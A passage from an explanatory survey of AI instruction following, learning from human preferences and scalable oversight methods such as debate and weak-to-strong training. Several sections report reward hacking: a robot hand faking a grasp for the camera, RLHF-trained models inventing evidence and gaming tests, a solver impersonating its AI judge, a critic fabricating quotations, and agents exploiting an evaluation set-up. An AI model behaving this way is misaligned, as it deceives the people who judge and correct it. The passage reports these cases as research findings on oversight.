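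Adding a second reward from a reward model that judges general quality restored most of the lost quality but removed most of the gain on new constraints. Tülu 3 trained this way reached only 30 per cent on IFBench.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's IFBench score rose from 27 to 43 per cent, but on another set of prompts the median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 28.5, and later to 18. Its scores fell slightly on two tests that also judge the content of the answer.

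Goldstein and colleagues built an alternative in which the model drafts a document and the reward also depends on what each part says. Training on this avoided the collapse into bare keywords. It raised the model's score on their own test from 42 to 82 per cent, but its scores on IFBench and the two outside tests each rose by less than one point. Each kind of training mostly taught the model to follow the kind of instruction it contained.

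Their test also gives scores for 2026 models. In most of its tasks, each constraint, such as "write this section in German", applies to one part of the document. In the rest, every constraint applies to the whole answer.

| Model | Constraints on parts of the document | Constraints on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
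| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

The right-hand column may understate what the models can do. The software that generates the tasks doesn't check all of a task's constraints against one another, so some may conflict. Another language model does part of the marking, and its marks agree only moderately well with those of human markers.

Scores on IFBench have risen sharply. LLM Stats' *IFBench*, a public leaderboard, lists Qwen3.5-27B at 76.5 per cent, and the same site lists it at 95.0 per cent on IFEval. The site collects results and doesn't run a controlled comparison. It also ranks Hermes 3 70B, an older model, first on IFBench with 81.2 per cent, which may be a misfiled result. If the Qwen figures are right, the gap between the two tests is much smaller than in 2025, though it remains. It is harder to say what the smaller gap means, because IFBench's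 58 types have been public since 2025 and developers could have trained on them too, as they apparently did with IFEval's.

### Instructions that go against habit

Lack of skill is a less likely explanation for a failure when the model has just done the underlying task correctly. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) gave five sizes of Qwen3.5 familiar tasks, then repeated them with an unusual instruction. The models had to choose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the correct answer to a sum.

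The researchers then took the items a model had answered correctly under the usual instruction and calculated the percentage for which it gave the same answer under the unusual one. A high percentage means the model kept doing the familiar task.

| Parameters | Choose a wrong answer (school reading test) | Report the opposite sentiment (film reviews) | Double the answer (arithmetic problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
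| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest models almost always chose the right answer when asked for a wrong one. This is close to a pure failure to follow the instruction, because picking one of the other three letters takes no extra skill. The largest model rarely failed this way on the reading test. But on the arithmetic problems, it ignored the instruction to double more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did, although it solved 97 per cent of them. The highest figure in that column means little, because it belongs to the smallest model, which solved only about 16 of the 180 problems.

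The failure rate also depended on wording. The researchers phrased each unusual instruction in three ways, and the table gives averages across the three. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57 per cent with a standard deviation of 47, so it must have been very high for some phrasings and very low for others.

The models also answered with their written reasoning switched off. A model that could first work out the right answer and then change it might do better. All five models come from one family, and the largest is far smaller than leading systems, so the results do not show how those systems behave. The trend suggests that larger models do better at simple reversals of this kind, though size helps less steadily with doubling.

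### Four household chores and two others

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, tested whether training on some chores carries over to others in ALFWorld, a simulated home that an agent explores by typing commands. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on four types of chore: moving an object, examining one under a lamp, cleaning one and putting it away, and heating one and putting it away. They then tested it on cooling an object and putting it away, and on moving two objects.

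| Method | Four trained chores | Cool and put away | Move two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, no training | 44.8–91.9% | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.9–95.5% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| Training across repeated attempts | 89.5–100% | 81.0% | 50.2% |

Even ordinary training on four chores raised success on each of the other two by about 15 percentage points. The last method did better. It let the agent try the same job up to three times and write itself notes between attempts, and it credited early attempts for later successes. This encouraged the agent to explore first and then use what it found.

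The two unseen chores closely resembled the trained ones. Cooling a potato differs from heating one mainly in the appliance, and moving two objects means doing one familiar job twice. Among the four degrees of novelty, these chores are closer to new combinations than to new tasks. We also can't tell from the success rates whether the system failed because it pursued the wrong goal or because it couldn't complete the right one.

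Retrying requires a signal of whether each attempt succeeded and a way to start again from the same state. The simulated home provides both, but many real jobs do not. For example, an assistant that has written to a cousin about a death cannot take the message back.

### How many examples an unfamiliar wording costs

Tong and colleagues offer a theory of when examples in a prompt can make up for an unfamiliar instruction. They compare the probability a model gives to an answer with the probability it would give if it knew which task the user meant. If the task was in training, and the number of examples *N* is large enough, the difference is at most:

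*β* × e^(−*αN*) + *ε*

The rate *α* reflects how well the examples distinguish the intended task from its closest rival. The factor *β* combines everything that does not grow with the number of examples, such as the task's prior probability. The last term, *ε*, accounts for the difference between the real model and an ideal reasoner. Each extra example cuts the first part by the same fraction.

For an instruction that training paired with the task, this follows from multiplying the weights described earlier. An instruction that training never paired with it is harder to handle, because one of those weights is zero. Tong and colleagues get around this by starting from a familiar wording and extending the model's scores smoothly to the unfamiliar one, assuming that the scores stay finite along the way. Training data alone cannot confirm this assumption, because it contains no examples of the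 unfamiliar pairing.

Under that assumption, a strange wording used consistently lowers the odds of the right task only once. Suppose it makes the wrong task look 1,000 times as probable as the right one, and each example doubles the odds of the right one. After ten examples the odds are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the right task. Repeating the same odd label beside each example doesn't lower the odds further, because the copies add no information.

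If every example has a different misleading label, however, the penalties accumulate along with the evidence. Suppose each example doubles the odds and its label divides them by three. Each new pair then multiplies the odds by two thirds, so adding examples lowers them. In this case the theory guarantees success only if the evidence grows faster than the total penalty from the labels.

If the real model differs from the ideal reasoner, a user also cannot remove *ε* from the formula by adding examples. For an unfamiliar wording, *ε* can change with the number of examples, and Tong and colleagues need a further assumption to keep it small.

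They tested Qwen3-235B on arithmetic. Each prompt contained up to 50 worked sums of three-digit numbers, followed by one fixed problem whose answer was 1345. In one version, every worked sum had a multiplication sign in place of the plus sign. At first, each added example sharply changed the model's probabilities for the correct digits, but they gradually settled. In another version, the sign varied at random between multiplication, division and subtraction, and the probabilities still changed sharply after dozens of examples. This fits the theory, but the experiment measured how stable the probabilities were on a single problem, not how often the model was right.

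Another experiment varied how clearly the examples showed the task, which was to name the sport associated with a country. Some sets used distinctive national sports, which point clearly to one rule, and others used sports that fitted several rules. With eight examples, Qwen3-235B answered 60 per cent of questions correctly with the distinctive sports and 20 per cent with the ambiguous ones. A smaller model scored 56 and 16 per cent. The models and the number of examples were the same in both conditions, so the clarity of the examples probably explains most of the difference.

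### Thirty familiar steps

In Tong and colleagues' theory, no prompt can select a task that was outside training, but a model may still carry out such a task as a series of familiar ones. At each step, the model only has to identify a familiar subtask, such as extracting a figure from a letter or checking a date. By their theorem, the error for the whole task is at most the sum of the errors of its steps.

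A small chance of error at each step adds up quickly over a long job, such as one with 30 steps that succeed or fail independently, where a single failure ruins the result.

| Reliability of each step | Chance that all 30 succeed |
|---|---|
| 99.8% | about 94% |
| 99% | about 74% |
| 95% | about 21% |

The theorem does not assume independence, so it guarantees less. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, the error probabilities sum to 0.30, so the chance of success is at least 70 per cent. At 95 per cent, they sum to 1.5, and the theorem guarantees nothing. An agent may do better than either calculation suggests if it checks its work and fixes its mistakes.

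A single unfamiliar step can also make a plan fail. Tong and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, on six-digit addition and then asked it to add seven-digit numbers. One plan used only operations the model had practised, such as six-digit addition, one-digit addition and multiplying by ten. The other included seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably. The first plan performed more consistently. The second did worse than having the model answer directly, so splitting up a task doesn't help if the steps are as unfamiliar as the task itself.

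The researchers supplied both plans themselves. Their theory takes the list of steps as given, and they acknowledge that finding it is a separate problem. For a novel task, most of the difficulty may lie in finding the steps. A plan for the dead father's account could consist entirely of familiar steps: search the mailbox, list everything that costs money, cancel each item. An assistant could carry out all of them perfectly and still cancel the chess newsletter that the family wanted. This would count as a success under the theorem, which measures error against the plan and not against what the daughter meant.

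### Games without instructions

A system that could work out its own goal would need no instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a set of simple video games that test whether AI systems can do this. The player is not told the rules or the aim. It has to try moves, observe what changes, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The games use no language and rely only on very basic knowledge. An earlier report by the foundation, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), lists "goal acquisition" among the abilities the games should demand.

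*Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays these games, describes their format and scoring. Each game is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones into harder puzzles. There are 25 public games and two more sets of 55 that the foundation keeps back. The score for a completed level is the number of actions a first-time human player took divided by the number the system took, squared. A system that needs 40 actions where a person needed 20 gets 25 per cent for that level. Later levels carry more weight, and unfinished ones earn nothing.

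A middling score is therefore hard to interpret. A system that worked out how to win every level of every game, but took twice as many actions as a person, would score 25 per cent. A system that finished only a few levels very efficiently could get the same score.

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them, but leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. The systems may have failed to find the goals, but trouble with the pictures or wasted moves could also explain the low scores.

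*DiG-bench* (2026) helps to separate these explanations with five text games whose logic imitates five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without receiving the rules, although leading models had scored below 1 per cent on the original games at launch. The text versions could not copy the spatial puzzles exactly, and clearing a level did not require using as few moves as a person. Even so, the result suggests that much of the early difficulty lay in handling pictures and using few moves, and that finding the goal may have been easier.

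Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore discover a goal that nobody had described to it, at least in small artificial worlds. This counts against the claim that AI systems can pursue only goals that someone has shown or told them. But these goals are built into the games. A player can test a guess by acting on it, completing a level confirms the guess, and a wrong move loses only a few points. The foundation also tested the games on people, who can solve all of them, so every game has a goal that a person can find by playing. An assistant sorting a dead man's mailbox could explore it for days without finding anything to confirm which newsletters his family wants to keep.

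## Teaching a simulated robot a backflip by comparing video clips

An ARC-AGI-3 game confirms a win, but a simulator has no built-in test for a good backflip, so a person has to convey what one is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in teaching a backflip to Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg and no arms. People can't demonstrate a backflip in that body because they would have to set the force at every joint from moment to moment. A formula that rewards a good backflip is also awkward to write, but anyone can watch two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip.

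About 900 such choices taught Hopper to flip backwards, land upright and flip again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person made them in less than an hour, while Hopper gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with height, effort in the joints and backward movement. This reward also produced a backflip, but one the team found much less elegant.

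That comparison is based on how two videos look, and the researchers made the 900 choices themselves. They tested the method more carefully on eight standard robot tasks, hiding the true reward from the learner. With 700 comparisons per task, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that used the true reward. Contractors who did not know how the algorithm worked made the human choices for most of these tasks.

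### From choices to a reward

The method repeats five steps:

1. Hopper acts under its current policy, which at first moves at random.
2. The software cuts clips of one or two seconds from the recording and shows a person two of them.
3. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't compare them, in which case the software discards the pair.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward model, a network that scores each moment of behaviour, so that its scores predict the person's choices.
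5. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model, and the new policy supplies the next clips.

Step 4 needs a rule that turns scores into a prediction. If *R*(A) is the sum of the reward model's scores over clip A, and *R*(B) the sum over clip B, then:

probability that the person prefers A = e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))

Suppose that Hopper leaves the ground and turns halfway over in clip A, which scores 2 in total, and topples onto its back in clip B, which scores 1. The formula gives a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 per cent, that the person will pick A. If they do, the algorithm slightly widens the gap between the scores. If they pick B, which had a predicted probability of only 27 per cent, the algorithm pushes the scores in the opposite direction almost three times as strongly. The prediction depends only on the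 difference between the totals, so it would be the same for 102 and 101.

Researchers also use this assumption, called noisy rationality, to infer a driver's aims. It implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, but a tired person can press the wrong button on any pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random. This lowers the 73 per cent to 71 per cent and caps every prediction at 95 per cent.

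The researchers asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them numerically. To choose informative pairs, the researchers trained three reward models and showed the person the pairs the models disagreed on most. Disagreement is a rough measure of the system's uncertainty, and on some tasks choosing pairs this way worked worse than choosing them at random.

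### New clips for new movements

Early in training, every clip shows a robot falling over, so the reward model learns to rank falls. Once Hopper can jump, it produces movements that no earlier clip contained, and some of the scores the model predicts for them will be too high. Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores highest, so Hopper would tend to drift towards these overrated movements. If people are still comparing clips, they will see such a movement and prefer something else, which brings its score down, much as the expert in DAgger corrects a learner that has strayed.

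Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain that the reward model had to estimate rewards for situations it had no feedback on, and could overestimate them. The full method collects comparisons throughout training, but less often as it goes on, at about half the rate when training has run for twice as long.

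### Recognising a result without producing it

A person comparing clips only has to recognise success, whereas a driver who teaches by demonstration has to drive well and Alice had to put her wishes into numbers. The daughter closing her father's email account may be unable to state a rule for which newsletters to keep, but she could probably choose between two lists. She would need to see both lists before the assistant cancelled anything, and she would not want to make 900 such choices.

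The backflip was new to Hopper, which started from random movements and had no recording of a backflip, but the people judging it already knew what one looks like. Each further behaviour needed its own comparisons. The researchers used 800 to teach another robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in a racing game to keep level with other cars. The method therefore teaches each new task through more training, and does not help an already trained system with an unfamiliar request.

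Developers of language models train one reward model on people's comparisons of answers to many different requests, so they don't need new comparisons for each request. They then use the reward model's scores to train the language model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model must therefore predict what people would prefer on requests for which nobody has compared answers.

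People can also fail to recognize good performance on a familiar task. A system trained with human judges never learned to beat the first level of the video game Q*bert. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the clips, which lasted one or two seconds, were too confusing to judge.

### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI reports a different failure with a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. A person judged its attempts on video, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

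The reward model had learned the person's choices correctly, but a real grasp and a fake one looked the same from that viewpoint, so the choices could not separate them, just as sorted invoices could not separate date from number. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The repair was easy once somebody had noticed the trick and knew what the video did not show.

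Errors in a long argument or a computer program are harder to make visible. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training teaches language models to exploit this difficulty. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

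| Task | Source of the reward in training | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% |
| Questions about a passage | General preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests of the program | 14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% |

The models' answers became barely more correct. After the training in the first row, the judges' error rate was worse than chance. They accepted 65.1 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41.0 per cent before the training. The trained models invented evidence or cherry-picked it from the passage. They also wrote less readable programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

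The models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the judges had little time. They would presumably have caught more if they'd had an afternoon for each answer. For the programs, the reward came from a script that imitated how students check code, so no reward model had learned from human choices. But more capable models write longer and more complex answers, and a developer who needs many thousands of judgements can't allow that long for each.

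Language models can judge faster than people, and developers now use them as judges in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model judging whether each answer was right. As training went on, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct answers fell. The solver had learned to assert things with authority, declare problems flawed, and add remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such impersonation.

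### Helpers for the judge

If work is too long or difficult for people to spot its errors, AI systems might help them judge it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed building up this help in stages, a method called *recursive reward modelling*. As the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes it, a first agent learns from human feedback alone, then helps people judge a second agent's work on a harder task. The second agent helps them judge a third, and so on. For example, nobody can tell at a glance which of two traffic plans for a city is better. But a user could train one helper to estimate journey times and another to estimate noise, check both helpers on single streets, and use their reports to compare the plans.

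The proposal assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it, and that each helper's job is simpler and narrower than the job it helps to judge. If both assumptions hold at every stage, a user could direct work far beyond what she could assess alone. But her share of the judging shrinks at each stage, and a helper that has learned to please her instead of informing her would distort every later stage that relies on it.

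In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested a single stage of help on checking facts in 1,918 AI-written sentences. An AI checker with a search engine was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of people working alone. The researchers ran the checker 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the checker 60.5 per cent. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and showing people the evidence the checker had found raised it to 91.3 per cent.

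Showing people the checker's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. Even the evidence stopped helping once they had practised the task, so a developer would have to keep testing whether the help still worked.

The main objection is that help makes people share the helper's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception, bias and unsafe plans. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model, in random order, with a reason for each. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent, but their accuracy on questions that Sonnet by itself got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. For a second kind of help, a Gemini model divided the question into parts and usually filled in most of them. This raised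 overall accuracy to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong still fell, from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent.

These comparisons are observational, so the help may not account for the whole drop. If it accounts for most of the drop, the help makes people more likely to agree with the AI when it is right but less likely to correct it when it is wrong, which is an overseer's main job. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, people judged correctly 89.7 per cent of the time without help, and 81.2 and 84.9 per cent of the time with the two kinds of help.

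### A critic paid to disagree

Geoffrey Irving and others proposed debate in 2018, a method in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who is right. The hope is that the judge will recognise a flaw when an opponent points it out, even if the judge would have missed it alone. In the case of the simulated hand, for example, a critic could have asked for a second camera.

Kenton and colleagues added such a critic to their mathematics experiment. After the solver gave its answer, the critic argued against it, and the judge read both. If the judge's votes gave the solver a reward of 0.75, the critic received 0.25. One network learned both the solver's and the critic's roles. The table shows the highest accuracy each kind of training reached on problems not used in training.

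| Training | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers in place of a judge | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The gain was small, at two percentage points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it fell without the critic. That stability is useful because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

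Some evidence also supports debate with human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half the people started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned it, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Debate clearly did better, although guessing would score 50 per cent. When a panel of judges took a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

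The objection to debate is that the critic is also rewarded for winning, which it can do by misleading the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this, but it also leaves the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference after training, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solver, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made the judge's decisions more accurate, even though the replies contained capitals and accusations.

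Whether debate helps seems to depend on the judge. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's, which went from 85.3 to 79.0. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal suggest a reason in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). In their tests on code and logic problems, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. A judge can check claims in mathematics, code and logic step by step, but has much less to check when deciding between two accounts of what a family would want to keep.

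### A weak teacher and a strong student

Another approach accepts that the judge will make mistakes and asks whether the system can learn the right task anyway. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the usual experiment, which follows work by Burns and others in 2023. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, and it becomes the teacher. The teacher then labels new examples, mistakes included, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. Finally, the researchers train another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could have done. They measure success as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

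gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the copy that had correct labels. If the teacher scores 70 per cent, the student scores 85 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 0.75.

A student can outperform its teacher because a large model may already have the necessary ability from its original training. It then needs the teacher's labels mainly to identify the intended task, which it may still be able to do if the labels contain scattered mistakes. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because the student can learn to reproduce them. For example, a teacher that always prefers the more confident of two answers may train the student to do the same.

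The best recent result comes from AI systems that searched for better ways to train the student. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a teacher with about half a billion parameters trained a student with four billion to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. Their best method also recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code.

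It is doubtful how far this carries over to work that people can't judge, because the Claude agents could have their predictions scored against correct labels as often as they liked. They also sometimes exploited the set-up. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Anthropic disqualified such entries. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they drew out the model's own preferences too crudely, and they tried only one method.

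The difference in ability between teacher and student may also matter. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when both models had seven billion parameters than when the teacher had only 1.5 billion. People supervising a system far more capable than themselves would be at the unfavourable end of that range. They would also have no correct labels to train the ceiling model, so they could not calculate how much of the gap the student had recovered, or tell whether it had learned the task or their mistakes.

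## Agents that ask: filling gaps in an instruction during the work

A person who compares two backflips is judging attempts that the robot has already made. The daughter closing her father's email account can't work that way, because by the time she sees the result, the assistant will have sent its letters. It could instead stop when her instruction doesn't tell it what to do, and ask her. Developers can make this possible for language-model agents by giving them a tool that passes a question to the user and returns the answer. But the agent has to notice that something is missing, preferably before it has done half the job based on a guess.

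In the preprint *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers measured how much the timing of an agent's questions matters. They used 84 tasks, each with a piece of the instruction missing, based on three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (short jobs with software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated firm) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real programs). The missing piece could concern the goal (what to deliver), the input (where to find the data), a constraint (such as a threshold) or the context.

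The researchers switched off the agents' question tool and supplied the missing piece of the instruction themselves, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the actions that the same model needed, on average, when it had the full instruction. In two other conditions, the agent either had the full instruction from the start or never got the missing piece. Each agent tried each task three times per condition, over 6,000 runs in all. A task counted as a success if at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

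| When the agent got the missing piece | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| At 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

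In one MCP-Atlas task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. When the models had to guess, they produced JSON, a format meant for programs. When they learned 10 per cent of the way through the work that the user wanted CSV, they produced CSV from the start. When they learned at 50 per cent, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions and start again. When they learned at 90 per cent, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

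Gulati and colleagues explain this with a simple bound:

value of an answer now ≤ value of the same answer at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depended on the missing piece)

If eight of an agent's first ten actions depended on the file format, an answer about the format that arrives after those ten actions keeps at most a fifth of its value. Almost everything an agent does depends on the goal, so the researchers expected information about the goal to lose value quickly. They expected missing inputs to matter less, because an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can list the tables and look.

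They conclude that an agent should settle the goal within the first tenth of the work but can leave questions about inputs until about halfway. Their MCP-Atlas figures give some support for the first claim but less for the second. Having the goal from the start raised success by 0.40, and supplying it 30 per cent of the way through recovered a quarter of that gain. Having the input from the start raised success by 0.24, and supplying it at 30 or 50 per cent recovered only an eighth. By this measure, the input lost its value at least as fast as the goal.

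The results differed on SWE-Bench Pro, where both kinds of information still recovered more than half of the possible gain when they arrived 90 per cent of the way through the work. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than no answer. On TheAgentCompany, agents with the full instruction succeeded on only 20 per cent of the goal tasks, so there was little to gain from an answer at any point, and the results showed no pattern by timing.

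The groups are also small. The goal figures for MCP-Atlas come from 18 task-model pairs, so 0.78, 0.50 and 0.39 stand for 14, nine and seven successes. The tasks that went well under each timing were fairly consistent across models, which the researchers take as a sign that the effect comes from the tasks. But tasks that are hard for every model would produce the same consistency. The safest reading is that on short jobs with one right output format, learning the goal late can remove most of the benefit of learning it.

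### How often agents ask

In a separate part of the study, three models each worked through 100 sessions of incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany with the question tool switched on. A simulated user who had the missing text answered their questions. The prompt warned that the task might lack critical information and told the model to ask for it, but Gemini 3 Flash never did.

The tasks came from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project that built 285 incomplete tasks at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI systems. The project's software finds the pieces of information in a complete instruction, removes one or two, and runs agents on the result to check whether the gap makes them fail. Pu, Lee and colleagues also tested the same three models on TheAgentCompany, with very different results.

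| Model | Sessions with a question (Gulati and colleagues) | Average point of the first question | Runs with a question (Pu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the work | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the work | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | 32% |

The models rank in the same order, but the rates differ too much for any of them to be a fixed property of a model. They evidently depend heavily on the selection of tasks and the surrounding prompt. Gulati and colleagues also report that no model asked for goal information at the best time. However, they took that best time mainly from MCP-Atlas, and goal information hadn't helped at any time on the office tasks where they counted the questions.

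Asking helped in Pu and colleagues' experiments. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 47 per cent of the incomplete tasks without the question tool and 78 per cent with it, although it had completed all of them when given the full instruction. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 improved from 69 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 per cent of its SWE-Bench Pro runs and did not improve, but it already completed 79 per cent of the tasks by guessing.

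The form of the gap also matters. Pu and colleagues sometimes deleted a detail and sometimes replaced it with a vague phrase such as "the file". The vague phrase could do more harm, because agents often made a confident wrong assumption about which file it meant, whereas they noticed more easily when a detail was simply missing.

### When a question is worth its cost

Every question interrupts someone, so an agent that asks about everything may be slower than doing the job by hand. In the simplest case, where the user knows the answer and a right guess costs nothing, a question pays when:

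chance that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

Suppose that the daughter needs two minutes to read and answer a question about the chess newsletter, and that undoing a wrong cancellation would take her 30 minutes. If the assistant puts the chance of a wrong guess at 20 per cent, guessing would lose her six minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. Asking saves her time whenever that chance is above 2/30, or about 7 per cent. A mistaken message to a cousin who has not heard about the death would do much more harm, and nobody could undo it. If we treat that harm as equal to losing 1,000 minutes of her time, the assistant should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.2 per cent.

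Here, the harm from a wrong guess means only the harm that an answer can still prevent, so late questions are usually less useful. For example, an assistant that has already written to the cousin gains nothing by asking whether it should have.

Agents adjust how often they ask when someone tells them how disruptive their questions would be. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user in 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. When they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions, and its average score for partial progress was 16.7 points higher than when it worked without asking. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When they described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. Compared with the runs that had no description, the 80 extra questions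 for the supervisor added about 0.03 points each, while dropping 62 questions for the executive lost about 0.1 points each. The model seems to have dropped the least useful questions first, as it should under the formula.

But the formula uses the agent's own estimate of the chance that it is wrong. If the assistant assumes that nobody wants the chess newsletter, it may put that chance at 1 per cent. Guessing then appears to waste an average of 0.3 minutes, while asking takes two, so the assistant cancels the newsletter without asking. Telling it to ask whenever a question would save time would change nothing, because its arithmetic is already correct. In the extreme case, the agent doesn't notice that it has made a choice, so it has no estimate to put into the formula.

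### Gaps that agents do not notice

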